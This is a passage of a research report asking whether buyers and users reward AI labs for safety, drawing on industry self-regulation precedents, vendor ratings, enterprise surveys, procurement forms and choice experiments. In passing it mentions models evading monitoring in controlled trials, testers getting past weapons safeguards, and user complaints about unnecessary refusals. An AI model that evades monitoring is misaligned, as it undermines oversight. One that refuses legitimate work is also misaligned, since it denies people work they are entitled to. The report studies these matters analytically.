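The programme may still have helped its members' reputations. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one company did less harm to the others after the industry set up the programme. King and Lenox described how this could protect poor performers. A careless company is harder to pick out when every company displays the same commitment and outsiders cannot check it.

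In 2005 Responsible Care began to require certification by outside auditors. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no detectable effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant change in accidents at 1,136 facilities. Outside inspection apparently does little if the inspector checks management procedures and nobody is penalized for poor results.

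King and Lenox contrast this with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body that the political scientist Joseph Rees credits with making nuclear plants safer. It had far fewer members, and they hardly competed with one another. A regulator also backed it. The institute twice passed its assessments to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Frontier labs are also few in number, but they compete harder than the nuclear operators did.

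### ISO 14001 and export customers

Customers were not the main audience for Responsible Care, but they may have been important in spreading ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management introduced in 1996. To earn a certificate, an organisation must set environmental goals, assign responsibility for them, keep records, and satisfy an outside auditor that the system works. The standard does not set a limit on pollution. By the end of 2009, more than 220,000 facilities in over 150 countries had certificates.

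Prakash and Potoski (2006), in *Racing to the Bottom?*, tracked the spread of ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, through 108 countries over seven years. They found that trade encouraged companies to adopt the standard when their country's main export markets had already adopted it. Critics of globalisation had argued that trade pushes countries to weaken their environmental rules. The finding is consistent with foreign customers asking suppliers for the certificate, but national data cannot rule out other explanations, such as exporters learning about the standard through their business contacts.

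This may be the most encouraging of the four cases for the race-to-the-top claim. The people who benefit from lower emissions live near the factory, while the customer may live on another continent. If customers still helped spread the standard, they spread a practice that mainly protects third parties, contrary to the simple externality argument. Some customers may have wanted to protect their own reputations, and asking a supplier for a certificate takes little effort.

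Whether the certificate reduced pollution depended on the country and the pollutant. Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied nearly 3,700 American facilities and found that those with certificates complied better with clean-air law than they would have otherwise. Their international study, *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law* (2014), covers 159 countries for air pollution and 73 for water pollution. In countries with lax environmental rules, more certificates went with lower sulphur dioxide emissions. Certificates had no effect on these emissions in countries with strict rules, and no effect on water pollution anywhere. Potoski and Prakash attribute the difference between pollutants to companies concentrating on air pollution because it is more visible.

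The effect was therefore largest where the law was weak and the public could notice an improvement. AI law is still fairly weak in most places, so a comparable standard might have some effect. But the safeguards against the worst AI risks are more like the water pollution case, because few people outside a lab would notice if they improved.

### Ratings and certificates for AI vendors

A company choosing an AI vendor today can consult several sources of information about safety. They measure quite different things.

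| Source | What it measures | Who judges | What the buyer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | A lab's safety policies and conduct, including its plans for extreme risks | Independent experts, using public material and a company survey | Public letter grades |
| SaferAI ratings | How well a lab identifies and manages serious risks | SaferAI, using the lab's published policies | Public percentage scores |
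| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether an organisation has a working system for managing AI | An outside auditor that the organisation pays | A certificate |
| SOC 2 report | Controls over security and, optionally, matters such as privacy | An accounting firm that the vendor pays | Usually a confidential report |
| Procurement questionnaire | Whatever the buyer asks about | The buyer, relying on the vendor's answers | The answers and any supporting documents |

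The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, publishes the AI Safety Index. The index most resembles a restaurant grade card. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, including xAI and Meta, were in the D range. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that humans might not be able to control.

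A buyer who relied on these letters would have had no reason to prefer Anthropic, the safety-branded vendor, to OpenAI. SaferAI, a French non-profit that assesses labs' risk management, also scored the two closely in July 2025, giving Anthropic 35 percent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18. In the same month, however, the AI Safety Index placed Google DeepMind clearly above Meta. The two organisations use different criteria, so neither ranking is necessarily wrong, but a purchasing manager who read both would not know whether Google DeepMind or Meta is more careful.

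Both ratings give weight to the safety of third parties. Unlike with the other instruments, a buyer who only wanted a vendor with a good overall grade would therefore reward safeguards against catastrophe without having thought about them, much as customers of ISO 14001-certified firms may have rewarded cleaner air in a distant town.

That could happen only if buyers use the grades, and there is little public evidence that they do. No study comparable to Jin and Leslie's appears to link a lab's grade to its revenue. The experience with Yelp suggests that part of the problem may be where the grades appear. A report on a non-profit's website reaches mostly people who already follow AI safety. If cloud providers showed a grade beside each model in their catalogues, buyers would see it while choosing.

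Security attestations affect purchases much more directly. Business customers commonly ask software vendors for a SOC 2 report before they sign, and a vendor without one can lose the sale, so every AI company that sells to businesses has a strong reason to get one. But the report covers matters such as who can access customer data and how the vendor responds to a breach, so a lab could pass with no safeguards against biological weapons. Buyers can in principle ask about anything in a procurement questionnaire, but they have to think of the question and then judge an answer that the vendor wrote.

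ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the closest AI equivalent of ISO 14001. Like the environmental standard, it requires policies, risk assessments and regular reviews, but it sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. Amazon Web Services announced its certification in November 2024, and Anthropic announced its own in January 2025. If certification follows the same pattern as ISO 14001, it will spread widely among companies that sell to large customers but will be a poor indicator of which ones are safe. The evidence from Responsible Care is another reason not to assume that audits change results.

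The California and New York laws on AI safety frameworks give raters more information, but neither yet requires a standard grade that lets customers compare vendors, like the restaurant hygiene grades Los Angeles required.

### Harm without an accident record

A crash test is useful because researchers can check it against thousands of real crashes. If drivers had died just as often in cars with good ratings as in cars with poor ones, the IIHS would have had to change the test. Nobody can check an AI safety grade this way, because there have been no AI catastrophes to count, so raters cannot know whether they have weighted each safeguard correctly.

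Waiting for a safety record to build up would not help buyers much. Suppose one lab has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has a 1 in 100 chance. After ten years, the safer lab would have a 99 percent chance of a clean record and the more dangerous one a 90 percent chance. Buyers would probably see no difference between their records over the decade, and the first clear evidence of the difference in risk would be a catastrophe.

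This difficulty arises even with much more common harms. King and Lenox did not measure chemical companies' performance by their accidents because accidents were too rare to be informative. Los Angeles County had between 309 and 431 hospital admissions a year for food-related illness in the late 1990s, and an outbreak linked to one egg ranch misled researchers about the effect of restaurant grade cards. While designing a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle, Ho and colleagues found that even a true 20 percent reduction in admissions would be hard to detect.

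Cars also stay roughly as they were when the institute tested them. An AI vendor may change its model several times a year, and a customer can change the model's behaviour further by connecting it to other software or giving it new instructions, so a grade may be out of date before the contract ends.

Raters can measure proxies for catastrophic harm, as King and Lenox did with emissions. They could record how long skilled testers take to get past a model's weapons safeguards, or how often a model evades monitoring in a controlled trial. Someone would still need enough access to collect these measurements and enough independence to publish a bad result, which is an argument for placing outside assessors inside the labs. King and Lenox had a simpler source of data, because a law required every sizeable chemical plant to report what it released, whether or not its customers had asked.

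## What enterprise buyers say they weigh when choosing a model vendor

Most surveys of how companies choose an AI vendor put security at or near the top, but "security" usually means protection of the buyer's own data and systems. Some of the best-known surveys also come from firms that have invested in one of the vendors. For both reasons, the surveys seem to be limited evidence that a careful lab can win customers.

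### What the investors found

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, regularly reports on how businesses use AI. Its 2024 report contains the survey result most favourable to the race-to-the-top claim. Organisations moving to a new language model most often cited "security and safety considerations" (46 percent), ahead of price (44 percent), performance (42 percent) and expanded capabilities (41 percent) (quoted in Willison, 2024).

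These percentages add up to 173, so respondents could evidently give more than one reason. A two-point lead over price would be within the margin of error even in a random sample of 1,000 people. It is also unclear what respondents meant by safety, which could cover anything from access controls to weapons filters. The same passage links Anthropic's growth that year to companies that left OpenAI's GPT-4 when Claude 3.5 Sonnet became the strongest model available.

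By mid-2025, Menlo Ventures (2025) had concluded that the buyers it surveyed pay for the best performance even when cheaper models would do. The survey covered 150 technical leaders at start-ups and large companies that were building AI applications. In the previous year, 66 percent had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider, 23 percent had not changed models, and only 11 percent had switched vendors.

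Buyers may still have cared about security. The 2024 figures show the reasons people gave, while the 2025 conclusion relies heavily on which models they switched to. The people who build applications may also care more about performance than their company's lawyers do.

Only 11 percent of buyers in the 2025 survey switched vendors, so safety had few switching decisions to influence. If 46 percent of those buyers had security or safety among their reasons, about 5 percent of all buyers switched partly for that reason. This estimate is rough because the two percentages come from different surveys. It also leaves out companies buying AI for the first time, which matter a great deal in a market growing this fast.

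Menlo's later reports also attribute Anthropic's success to what its models can do. *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) attributed it to the company's lead in coding. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, published in November 2026, put Anthropic's share of business spending on API access at 55 percent, up from 40 percent a year earlier. OpenAI's share rose from 27 to 31 percent and Google's fell from 21 to 9 percent. Menlo explained that "money follows capability", but the report's key findings include no figures on why buyers chose their vendors.

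Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, also found that capability mattered most when it surveyed 100 senior executives at some of the world's largest companies (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*). The survey found that Anthropic had gained more ground than any other frontier lab since May 2025. Technology chiefs consistently said that rapid improvements in capability had led them to adopt AI for software development and data analysis, the areas where Anthropic was ahead.

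The two investors disagreed about which vendor led in spending. Wang and colleagues at Andreessen Horowitz found that OpenAI received about 56 percent of these companies' spending on models, but in December 2025 Tully and colleagues at Menlo had put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI by 40 percent to 27. Each firm had invested in the vendor its research showed in the lead. Different samples may explain part of the disagreement, since Menlo's estimate included start-ups and covered only API use, while Andreessen Horowitz studied large companies. The firms' agreement about buyers' reasons is more convincing because they have opposing interests.

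Trust mattered to the executives mainly as a reason to buy from established suppliers. When such a supplier offered a suitable product, 65 percent preferred it, citing trust, integration with existing systems and simpler purchasing. This trust benefits a company such as Microsoft, whichever lab made the model inside the product.

Trust in the labs themselves had also grown. About 80 percent of the companies were comfortable using models that the labs hosted directly, up from about 40 percent in March 2024. Wang and colleagues say both OpenAI and Anthropic benefited.

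These results are easiest to reconcile if buyers treat security as a minimum requirement. A company would rule out vendors that fail its security review, then pick the most capable of the rest. If so, customers can push every lab to the same standard of data protection, as the economic models predict. But a lab gains little from exceeding that standard, or from safeguards the review doesn't cover.

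### Surveys without an investor behind them

Morning Consult, a polling company rather than an investor, ran the largest recent survey, *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026). In July 2026 it questioned 3,003 American managers and executives, including 500 at companies with 5,000 or more employees. They rated how important each of 12 factors was in deciding whether to keep or change AI platforms.

At those largest companies, 78 percent called accuracy and quality of outputs "very important". Security, privacy and data handling followed at 75 percent, and legal, risk and compliance requirements at 73 percent. Total cost came eighth, at 52 percent, and ranked last at companies with 1,000 to 4,999 employees.

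Among the largest companies in the survey that had changed their AI set-up in the past year, 49 percent gave better model quality or performance as a major reason, 48 percent gave security, privacy or data governance, and only 22 percent gave lower cost. Quality and security were also close together in Menlo's 2024 results, so the concern with security isn't just a product of Menlo's stake in Anthropic.

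Buyers' concern about security did not lead them to clearly prefer Anthropic, the safety-branded vendor. Microsoft Copilot was approved or in use at 73 percent of the largest companies, Google's Gemini at 47 percent, ChatGPT Enterprise at 44 percent and Anthropic's Claude at 20 percent. These figures don't measure spending, and some Copilot features run on Claude. Even so, many buyers who rate security highly seem to think choosing Microsoft is enough to meet that concern.

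Morning Consult also conducted the survey behind Menlo's November 2026 report. The survey covered 400 American decision-makers who oversaw more than $4 billion of AI spending, according to *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 观察者网.

When buyers rate factors in a survey, they can easily call all of them important. Few technology managers would tell a pollster that security hardly matters. Respondents may also play down price because choosing the cheapest product sounds irresponsible.

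Security looks much less dominant when respondents apparently have to choose one main factor. Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, reports a VentureBeat survey of 107 organisations about the platforms they use to coordinate AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks. Flexibility was the most common choice at 29 percent, followed by security and permissions at 17 percent. Reliability in production and control over what agents do each got 15 percent, a close fit with a leading model got 10 percent, and total cost got 4 percent.

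The reported shares add up to 100 percent, which suggests that each respondent gave one answer. Security can therefore score 75 percent in one survey and 17 percent in another without buyers disagreeing. The low figure for cost may also understate how much it matters to buyers, since a quarter of respondents in the same VentureBeat survey said they controlled spending by sending heavy work to low-cost models.

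Small samples of volunteers also give unstable results. VentureBeat's August 2026 survey had 169 qualified respondents (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). OpenAI was the most common main platform, but Microsoft had led in July and Anthropic in June. Marshall warns against treating such changes as a trend because the sample changes too.

The ranking of buyers' concerns also changed. In the survey that Plumb describes, the top concern about platforms was limited security and permission controls, at 37 percent, while inflexibility about models and tools was at 16 percent. In the August survey, inflexibility ranked first, at 28 percent. Companies probably didn't change their minds that much in a few weeks.

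Senior buyers are hard to sample randomly. The executives in the Andreessen Horowitz survey came from a research company's database, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may over-represent companies that are advanced in using AI. Those companies may have stronger views about model quality than firms buying their first chatbot.

Other surveys also find that buyers rank security highly, but they provide little evidence about safety more broadly. IBM's *How to scale AI in 2026* reports that 60 percent of 400 technical and business respondents ranked security, compliance and regulatory requirements as the top factors in choosing AI models and tools. IBM sells AI governance products, so it has a commercial interest in this result. Verdantix's *Global Corporate Survey 2026*, which covers 306 senior executives in 38 countries, found that companies prioritised security and integration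 and preferred predictable prices.

Buyers' priorities can also change with costs. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) found that 23 percent of 102 respondents considered the price per million tokens (the units of text vendors charge for) when choosing AI infrastructure in September, up from 11 percent in August. VentureBeat judged the change statistically significant despite the small sample. If buyers are becoming more sensitive to price, vendors will find it harder to charge for safeguards that mainly protect people other than the buyer.

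### What the questions leave out

The table shows which factors appear in the written findings of the main surveys. A dash means the findings do not mention a factor, although the questionnaire may have included it. The percentages are not comparable between columns because the questions differed.

| Factor | Menlo 2024, quoted by Willison | Menlo Ventures, 2025 | Wang and colleagues | Morning Consult, largest companies | Plumb |
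|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | – | – | Accuracy, as a source of trust | 78%, accuracy and quality | 15%, reliability in production |
| Data protection | 46%, "security and safety" | – | A reason to prefer closed models | 75%, with security and privacy | 17%, security and permissions |
| Price | 44% | Less important than performance | Total cost discussed | 52%, total cost | 4%, total cost |
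| Capability | 42% performance, 41% expanded capabilities | Main reason for choices | Main reason for Anthropic's gains | Included in quality | 10%, fit with a leading model |
| Integration | – | – | A reason to prefer established suppliers | – | – |
| Refusal rates | – | – | – | – | – |
| Catastrophic-risk practices | – | – | – | – | – |

None of these findings separates catastrophic-risk practices from ordinary security. Menlo's 2024 category comes closest because it includes the word "safety", but it combines safety with security. Morning Consult's category of legal, risk and compliance requirements is also broad, though a manager at a bank who chose it was probably thinking of the bank's own legal exposure.

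The lack of a question about catastrophic risk in these surveys is weak evidence that buyers rarely raise it. Vendors and investors read the surveys to learn what wins sales, so if customers often asked whether a lab tested its models for dangerous biological capabilities, somebody would probably have added a question about it.

But the omission doesn't show that buyers are indifferent. Respondents can choose only from the listed answers, and a hospital executive who worried about AI-assisted bioweapons might have chosen "security" or "risk". For the same reason, a high score for security doesn't show that buyers want to pay to protect strangers.

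Researchers could ask buyers whether anyone involved in the purchase had read the vendor's frontier safety framework, and whether it had ever changed the decision. They could also ask what buyers would do if their vendor weakened its weapons safeguards but kept the same prices and data protection. These questions would be more useful than adding "prevents catastrophes" to a survey's list of criteria, because almost everyone would approve of that.

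The lack of data on refusals, in which a model declines a request whether or not it was harmful, is also a problem. If buyers leave a lab because its filters block legitimate work, customer pressure could weaken protections for third parties. The surveys might record such a complaint under quality or reliability, so demand for "reliable" AI could sometimes be demand for fewer safeguards.

Some buyers know too little about their models to reward the labs that made them for safety. In VentureBeat's September survey, 27 percent of the organisations that answered could not say with confidence which of their models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. Most organisations that ran open-weight models could not say whether any came from a Chinese lab. A buyer who does not know who developed a model is unlikely to know the developer's policy on catastrophic risk.

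The growing use of Chinese models also shows that buyers can treat data protection and third-party safety as separate concerns. In mid-2025 Menlo Ventures listed companies' reluctance to use Chinese firms' APIs as one reason open models were not gaining ground. 观察者网 reports that by September 2026, 89 percent of American businesses' spending on open models was going to Chinese models. Open models received only 4 percent of all model spending but handled 19 percent of usage.

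A company can run an open-weight model on its own computers, so its data never has to reach the developer. This may help explain the change, as may the models' low prices and the greater freedom to customise them. But running a model privately doesn't prevent its misuse elsewhere, because other people can download the same weights and try to remove the safeguards.

### What procurement documents ask for

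Procurement documents are better evidence than surveys in one respect, because they show which questions an organisation requires vendors to answer before a sale. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sends a questionnaire to suppliers of products with generative AI features that the ACLU cannot turn off. Its *Vendor Generative AI General Questionnaire* (2025) covers security, privacy, copyright, bias, fairness, transparency and environmental impact.

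Some buyers ask about harms that can affect people outside the purchase, such as bias and environmental damage, at least when those harms relate to the buyer's mission or reputation. The ACLU's stated list does not include weapons misuse or loss of control.

Public-sector documents mostly focus on the specific product and its documentation. Virginia ODGA's *AI Vendor Assessment Plan*, a form for the state's agencies, asks what the system does and whether it affects citizens or businesses. It also requires the vendor to document its models well and make them available for review.

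GovRAMP, a non-profit that assesses the security of cloud products for state and local governments, suggests asking vendors for existing documents instead of making them complete another form. It lists evidence that the vendor follows the American government's AI risk management framework, a model card, a standard vendor template from the city of San José, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but not a frontier safety framework.

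Procurement officers might receive some information about catastrophic risk without asking for it, because frontier labs often report tests for dangerous capabilities in the model card, the developer's description of a model and its limitations. This information would affect the labs' behaviour only if officers read it and were prepared to reject a model because of it.

No well-known procurement form appears to ask specifically for a frontier safety framework. Private companies rarely publish their questionnaires, so some may ask for one. Even in organisations with a careful purchasing process, employees adopt a lot of AI outside it. Tully and colleagues estimated in 2025 that 27 percent of business spending on AI applications started with individual users, compared with 7 percent for traditional software. The AI share could be close to 40 percent if it included tools that employees paid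 for on personal cards.

California may come closer to making third-party safety checks a condition of sale. On March 30, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on state AI purchases. According to Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026), the order gave two state departments 120 days to recommend new vendor certifications. It did not itself impose them.

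Governor Gavin Newsom's office said in its announcement, *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026), that companies should have responsible policies that prevent misuse of their technology and strong privacy and security standards. Misuse could include help with weapons, but StateScoop's examples were discrimination and privacy harms. According to Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), the order lacks the force of law and does not direct agencies to re-evaluate existing contracts, but it affects vendors across the country that want to sell to the state.

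Governments have a stronger reason than most customers to ask about catastrophic risk. If someone used an AI model to start an epidemic, California's government would have to treat the sick, including its own voters. State law already requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, so California could ask for one with almost no extra work for the vendor.

Government purchasing can also influence what other customers get. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the US government's purchasing power helped make its cybersecurity framework a de facto standard for governments and industries worldwide. An AI safety requirement might spread the same way if labs found it easier to use the same safeguards for all customers. But it would still be a government policy carried out through purchasing, so it would be weak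 evidence about whether ordinary businesses reward safety.

### Several vendors at once

Even buyers that care about safety often split their spending among several vendors. Wang and colleagues found that 81 percent of large companies were using or testing three or more model families, up from 68 percent less than a year earlier. IBM also reported that 81 percent used three or more generative AI models. In the Morning Consult survey, only 27 percent of the largest companies had one main platform for the whole business.

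Okta, which sells software for logging in to workplace applications, found the same pattern in access records from more than 20,000 organisations. In June 2026, most of its enterprise customers were using more than one AI platform. The true share is probably higher, since the records exclude models that companies reach through cloud providers.

Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on AI, including $300,000 with a careless lab. It decides it would prefer a more careful lab and moves a third of the careless lab's work there. The careless lab loses $100,000 a year but keeps $200,000 and remains an approved supplier. If the company had used the careless lab for everything and then switched completely, that lab would have lost $1 million a year.

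Using several vendors could also make it easier for buyers to reward safety. A company with contracts at two labs can move some work between them without a new purchasing process, so even a mild preference for the safer lab might have some effect. Whether this happens depends partly on how hard it is to change models.

Switching models can be very easy for simple requests. Many companies use routers, programs that choose a model for each request. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) quotes a co-founder of the router company Tetrate as saying that some customers no longer care which model they get. Before adopting automatic routing, Tetrate's customers check that the answers are as good as before and that costs have fallen. A lab's safety record will not affect which model a router chooses unless someone includes it in the routing rules.

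Replacing a model inside a finished application is much harder. In VentureBeat's October 2026 survey, 47 percent of respondents said their company had done this in the past year. Of those, 70 percent needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, including 36 percent that needed more than a month. Only 13 percent found it almost effortless. In 45 percent of cases, the company either reworked the application after performance fell or went back to the old model.

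PayPal's head of AI products gave one reason why switching models is difficult. A company that has fine-tuned a model, or trained it further on its own examples, has to repeat that work for the replacement. It is unlikely to spend a month doing so just because another lab has a slightly better policy on catastrophic risk.

Counting customers can overstate how much support a vendor has won. In VentureBeat's August survey, 45 organisations used Anthropic's agent platform, but only 17, or 38 percent, made it their main one. Of the 75 organisations using OpenAI's platform, 52, or 69 percent, did so. Payment data, such as that from the corporate card company Ramp, cannot show this difference because it records spending, not whether a company is building on a platform or just trying it.

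Divided spending also makes it harder for labs to learn what customers want. A sales team can ask a customer why it cancelled a large contract, but if the customer gradually sends more requests to another model, the losing lab may see only a fall in usage. Labs can't learn the reasons from VentureBeat's October survey either, because it had no question about why companies had changed models.

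## Experiments on what users will pay for and what they punish

In a choice experiment, participants see versions of a product that differ in several features, usually including price, and pick the one they would take. From enough of these choices, researchers can estimate how much of one feature people would give up to get another.

### How choices become dollar values

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) applied this method to 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. Zou works for Profound, a marketing technology firm. In June 2026, each participant made six choices between two hypothetical subscription plans, with the option of choosing neither. The plans differed in monthly price, whether humans reviewed conversations, whether the vendor trained its models on those conversations, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

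Zou then fitted a statistical model that gives each plan a score:

V = β₁ × Review + β₂ × Training + β₃ × Ads + β₄ × Price

Review, Training and Ads equal 1 if the plan has the feature and 0 if it does not. Each β is a weight that the model estimates from people's choices, and it is negative for anything they dislike. The probability that someone picks plan A over plan B is

exp(V_A) / (exp(V_A) + exp(V_B)).

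Suppose, for illustration, that the weight is −0.04 for each dollar of monthly price and −0.448 for human review. If two plans cost the same and only one involves human review, about 61 percent of people will pick the one without it. If that plan costs $11.20 more a month, the extra price lowers its score by 0.448 and people split evenly between the two. Avoiding human review is therefore worth $11.20 a month, which is 0.448 divided by 0.04.

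Zou found that participants would pay $6.46 a month to avoid sponsored answers but only $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training. The amount they would pay to avoid human review rose to $15.24 for highly sensitive tasks. Price was still the main reason for 38 percent of choices, and human review was the main reason for 29 percent.

No feature in the experiment concerned catastrophic risk, so the experiment cannot show whether anyone would pay for a filter against weapons misuse. User preferences may even work against third-party safety. Users would pay more to avoid human review of their conversations than for any other feature offered, but staff who read flagged conversations can catch people trying to misuse a model.

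The choices were also hypothetical. In real life, only 18 percent of participants had ever paid for a plan with better privacy, though more than 80 percent were concerned about how companies use their conversations. Roughly 60 percent did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations, and a vendor with a good policy gains little from customers who don't know what it is. Participants who did know had taken more steps to protect themselves, and this knowledge predicted such steps better than concern did.

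In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap among 300 American ChatGPT users. Although 82 percent considered chatbot conversations sensitive, 47 percent had discussed their health with ChatGPT and 35 percent had discussed their finances. On average, the participants were unwilling to let a chatbot see their email, search history or device, even in return for a subscription worth $200 a month.

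Tran and colleagues also asked each participant to rate 30 short scenarios in which some organisation received their conversations. People objected less if they had consented, or if the conversations were anonymous or had identifying details removed. Their objections did not detectably differ between hospitals and big technology companies. This suggests that specific guarantees matter more than the data holder's reputation, which would be a disadvantage for a vendor that relies on its reputation for care. But the scenarios compared types of organisation, not rival AI vendors.

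### Bidding for a privacy label

*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 610 participants and small real-money stakes, with 50 coins worth a dollar. Participants could take a standard basket of products worth 20 coins or let an AI personalise the basket, which raised its value to 35. Personalisation required sharing personal data, which might leak to a seller's pricing algorithm and raise a later price by 30 coins. In a comparison group, no data could leak, but a lottery with the same odds imposed the same surcharge.

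When participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30 percent, about half chose personalisation, the same share as in the lottery group. When they knew only that the chance was between 10 and 50 percent, 56 percent accepted the lottery, but only 42 percent accepted the risk of leaking their preferences and 34 percent the risk of leaking their age, gender and income. Customers of real AI vendors rarely know the odds of a leak, so a vendor that could credibly state a low risk might win over some of the people who now stay away.

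Participants then bid up to 30 coins each for a label that would remove the risk in a second round. A computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the label at that price. Because a higher bid makes a purchase more likely but does not raise the price drawn, participants do best by bidding what the label is worth to them.

The label's financial value was at most 15 coins, the full gain from personalisation. People who had chosen personalisation still bid 17.7 coins on average, and the others bid 13.6. At the known 30 percent risk of a leak, the expected loss was only 9 coins.

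Erlei and colleagues take this as evidence of strong demand for trustworthy labels, but that seems too generous for privacy, because people bid about as much in the lottery group, where they were only paying to avoid a surcharge. Participants seem to have been paying mostly for certainty about money. The bids also averaged only about 30 cents, and a participant who had no idea what to bid may have chosen something near the middle of the range. Privacy did matter more after a leak, since participants who learned that their data had leaked raised their bids by about 3 coins, while those who lost the lottery hardly changed theirs.

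The experiment still supports the usual remedy when buyers cannot tell careful vendors from careless ones, which is to give buyers reliable information. When people could buy such information about a risk to themselves, many did. But the label in the experiment was always right, and Erlei and colleagues point out that Apple's privacy labels for apps do not always match the apps' policies.

### Avoiding harm as a product feature

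No published experiment appears to test how people choose between AI vendors with different safety records or frontier safety frameworks. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. The researchers asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose between AI systems for medical treatment, a bank loan or education. Each system had four ethical features from a list of 11, which included being designed to avoid harm.

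Harm avoidance ranked fifth, behind privacy, fairness, transparency and trust. Based on the model's weights, replacing the lowest-ranked feature (solidarity) with harm avoidance would raise a system's chance of being chosen from 50 to about 54 percent. Replacing it with privacy would raise the chance to 56 percent.

These averages combine very different groups. For the 8 percent of participants whom Carroll and colleagues call "safety conscious", the same swap would raise the chance to about 89 percent. The largest group, at 47 percent, was "ethically disengaged" and clearly preferred only that someone be responsible for the system. A vendor could perhaps build a business on the 8 percent, but its rivals could ignore them without losing much.

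Even the safety-conscious group may have been thinking of their own safety. Harm avoidance mattered more when the system would help treat the participant's illness, and less for loans and education. Sustainability and solidarity, which mostly benefit other people, came last overall. These results fit the economists' prediction that buyers pay little to protect strangers, although the experiment had no prices and described each feature only briefly.

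The prediction would not be hard to test directly. Researchers could repeat Zou's experiment with one more feature, such as whether independent testers had managed to get help with a biological weapon from the vendor's model. If participants would pay several dollars more a month for a model that hadn't given such help, that would be evidence against the externality argument. Participants would need to choose a subscription they would actually receive and pay for, because looking public-spirited costs them nothing in a hypothetical choice.

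### Trust among users and non-users

Zou also asked participants to rank AI providers by how much they trusted them. Claude was in the top three for 76 percent of its users and 41 percent of people who knew of it but did not use it, the largest gap for any provider. ChatGPT's gap was 24 points, and 54 percent of the people who knew of it but did not use it placed it in their top three. For Gemini, 60 percent of such non-users did.

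Zou concludes that people come to trust Claude by using it, but acknowledges that a single survey cannot rule out the reverse, that people who already trust Claude are more likely to choose it. About 79 percent of participants knew of Claude and 34 percent had used it in the past month. The reverse explanation would not require an extreme difference in use. Even if using Claude had no effect on trust, the same gap in trust between users and non-users would appear if 58 percent of the people who trusted Claude used it, compared with 23 percent of the people who did not trust it.

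Whether people choose Claude because they already trust it matters for the race-to-the-top claim. If a reputation for care brings people to Claude, rivals have a reason to earn the same reputation. If people come for some other reason and learn to trust Claude later, safety did not attract them, though it might help keep them. Coding is an obvious candidate for that other reason, since Claude was the main assistant for 33 percent of participants who used AI for coding but only 7 percent of participants overall. Someone whose code works may come to trust the vendor without knowing anything about its safety practices.

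Both could be true. A trial that gave free subscriptions to randomly chosen people and measured their trust before and after would help separate them.

Whatever the direction, Anthropic's safety brand does not seem to have made much impression on people who don't use Claude. Selection could explain part of the low figure, since people who trusted Claude may already have become users, leaving mostly sceptics among the non-users. But selection should affect ChatGPT even more, since 86 percent of participants used it, and its non-users still trusted it more than Claude's non-users trusted Claude, probably partly because ChatGPT is better known. Among the 592 participants who ranked both, 59 percent placed Claude above ChatGPT.

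### Refusals for lack of knowledge

Users can also punish a vendor for being careful, most clearly when its model refuses to answer. A model may refuse because it does not know the answer, which protects the user from a false one, or because the answer could be dangerous, which often protects somebody else.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed 388 people, recruited mainly through technology forums. Of the 170 responses about frustrations, 22 percent mentioned made-up information and 15 percent mentioned censorship or unnecessary refusals. No other complaint was more common. Awan and colleagues describe the two as a direct trade-off, because stricter filters may reduce false answers but annoy users. That is reasonable for a model that declines when unsure, but a filter that blocks questions about weapons does not make a model's citations more accurate.

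*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 599 Americans on AI refusals for lack of knowledge. Everyone saw 18 questions with an AI's responses, some true and some false. One group saw no refusals, while the others saw either two or four. Some refusals included a reason, for example that the AI had found conflicting information.

Participants were most satisfied with true answers and least satisfied with refusals. They preferred false answers to refusals even though they rated the false answers less accurate than the true ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, a refusal without an explanation scored about 1.2. With an explanation, the score rose to 1.9 when refusals were rare, but only to 1.4 when they were frequent, which was not a statistically significant change.

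In a test by Nahar and colleagues, a model's caution did not make up for this by adding credibility. Participants considered the answers of a system that sometimes refused no more accurate than those of a system that never did, even though people could reasonably trust a system's answers more if it sometimes admits ignorance.

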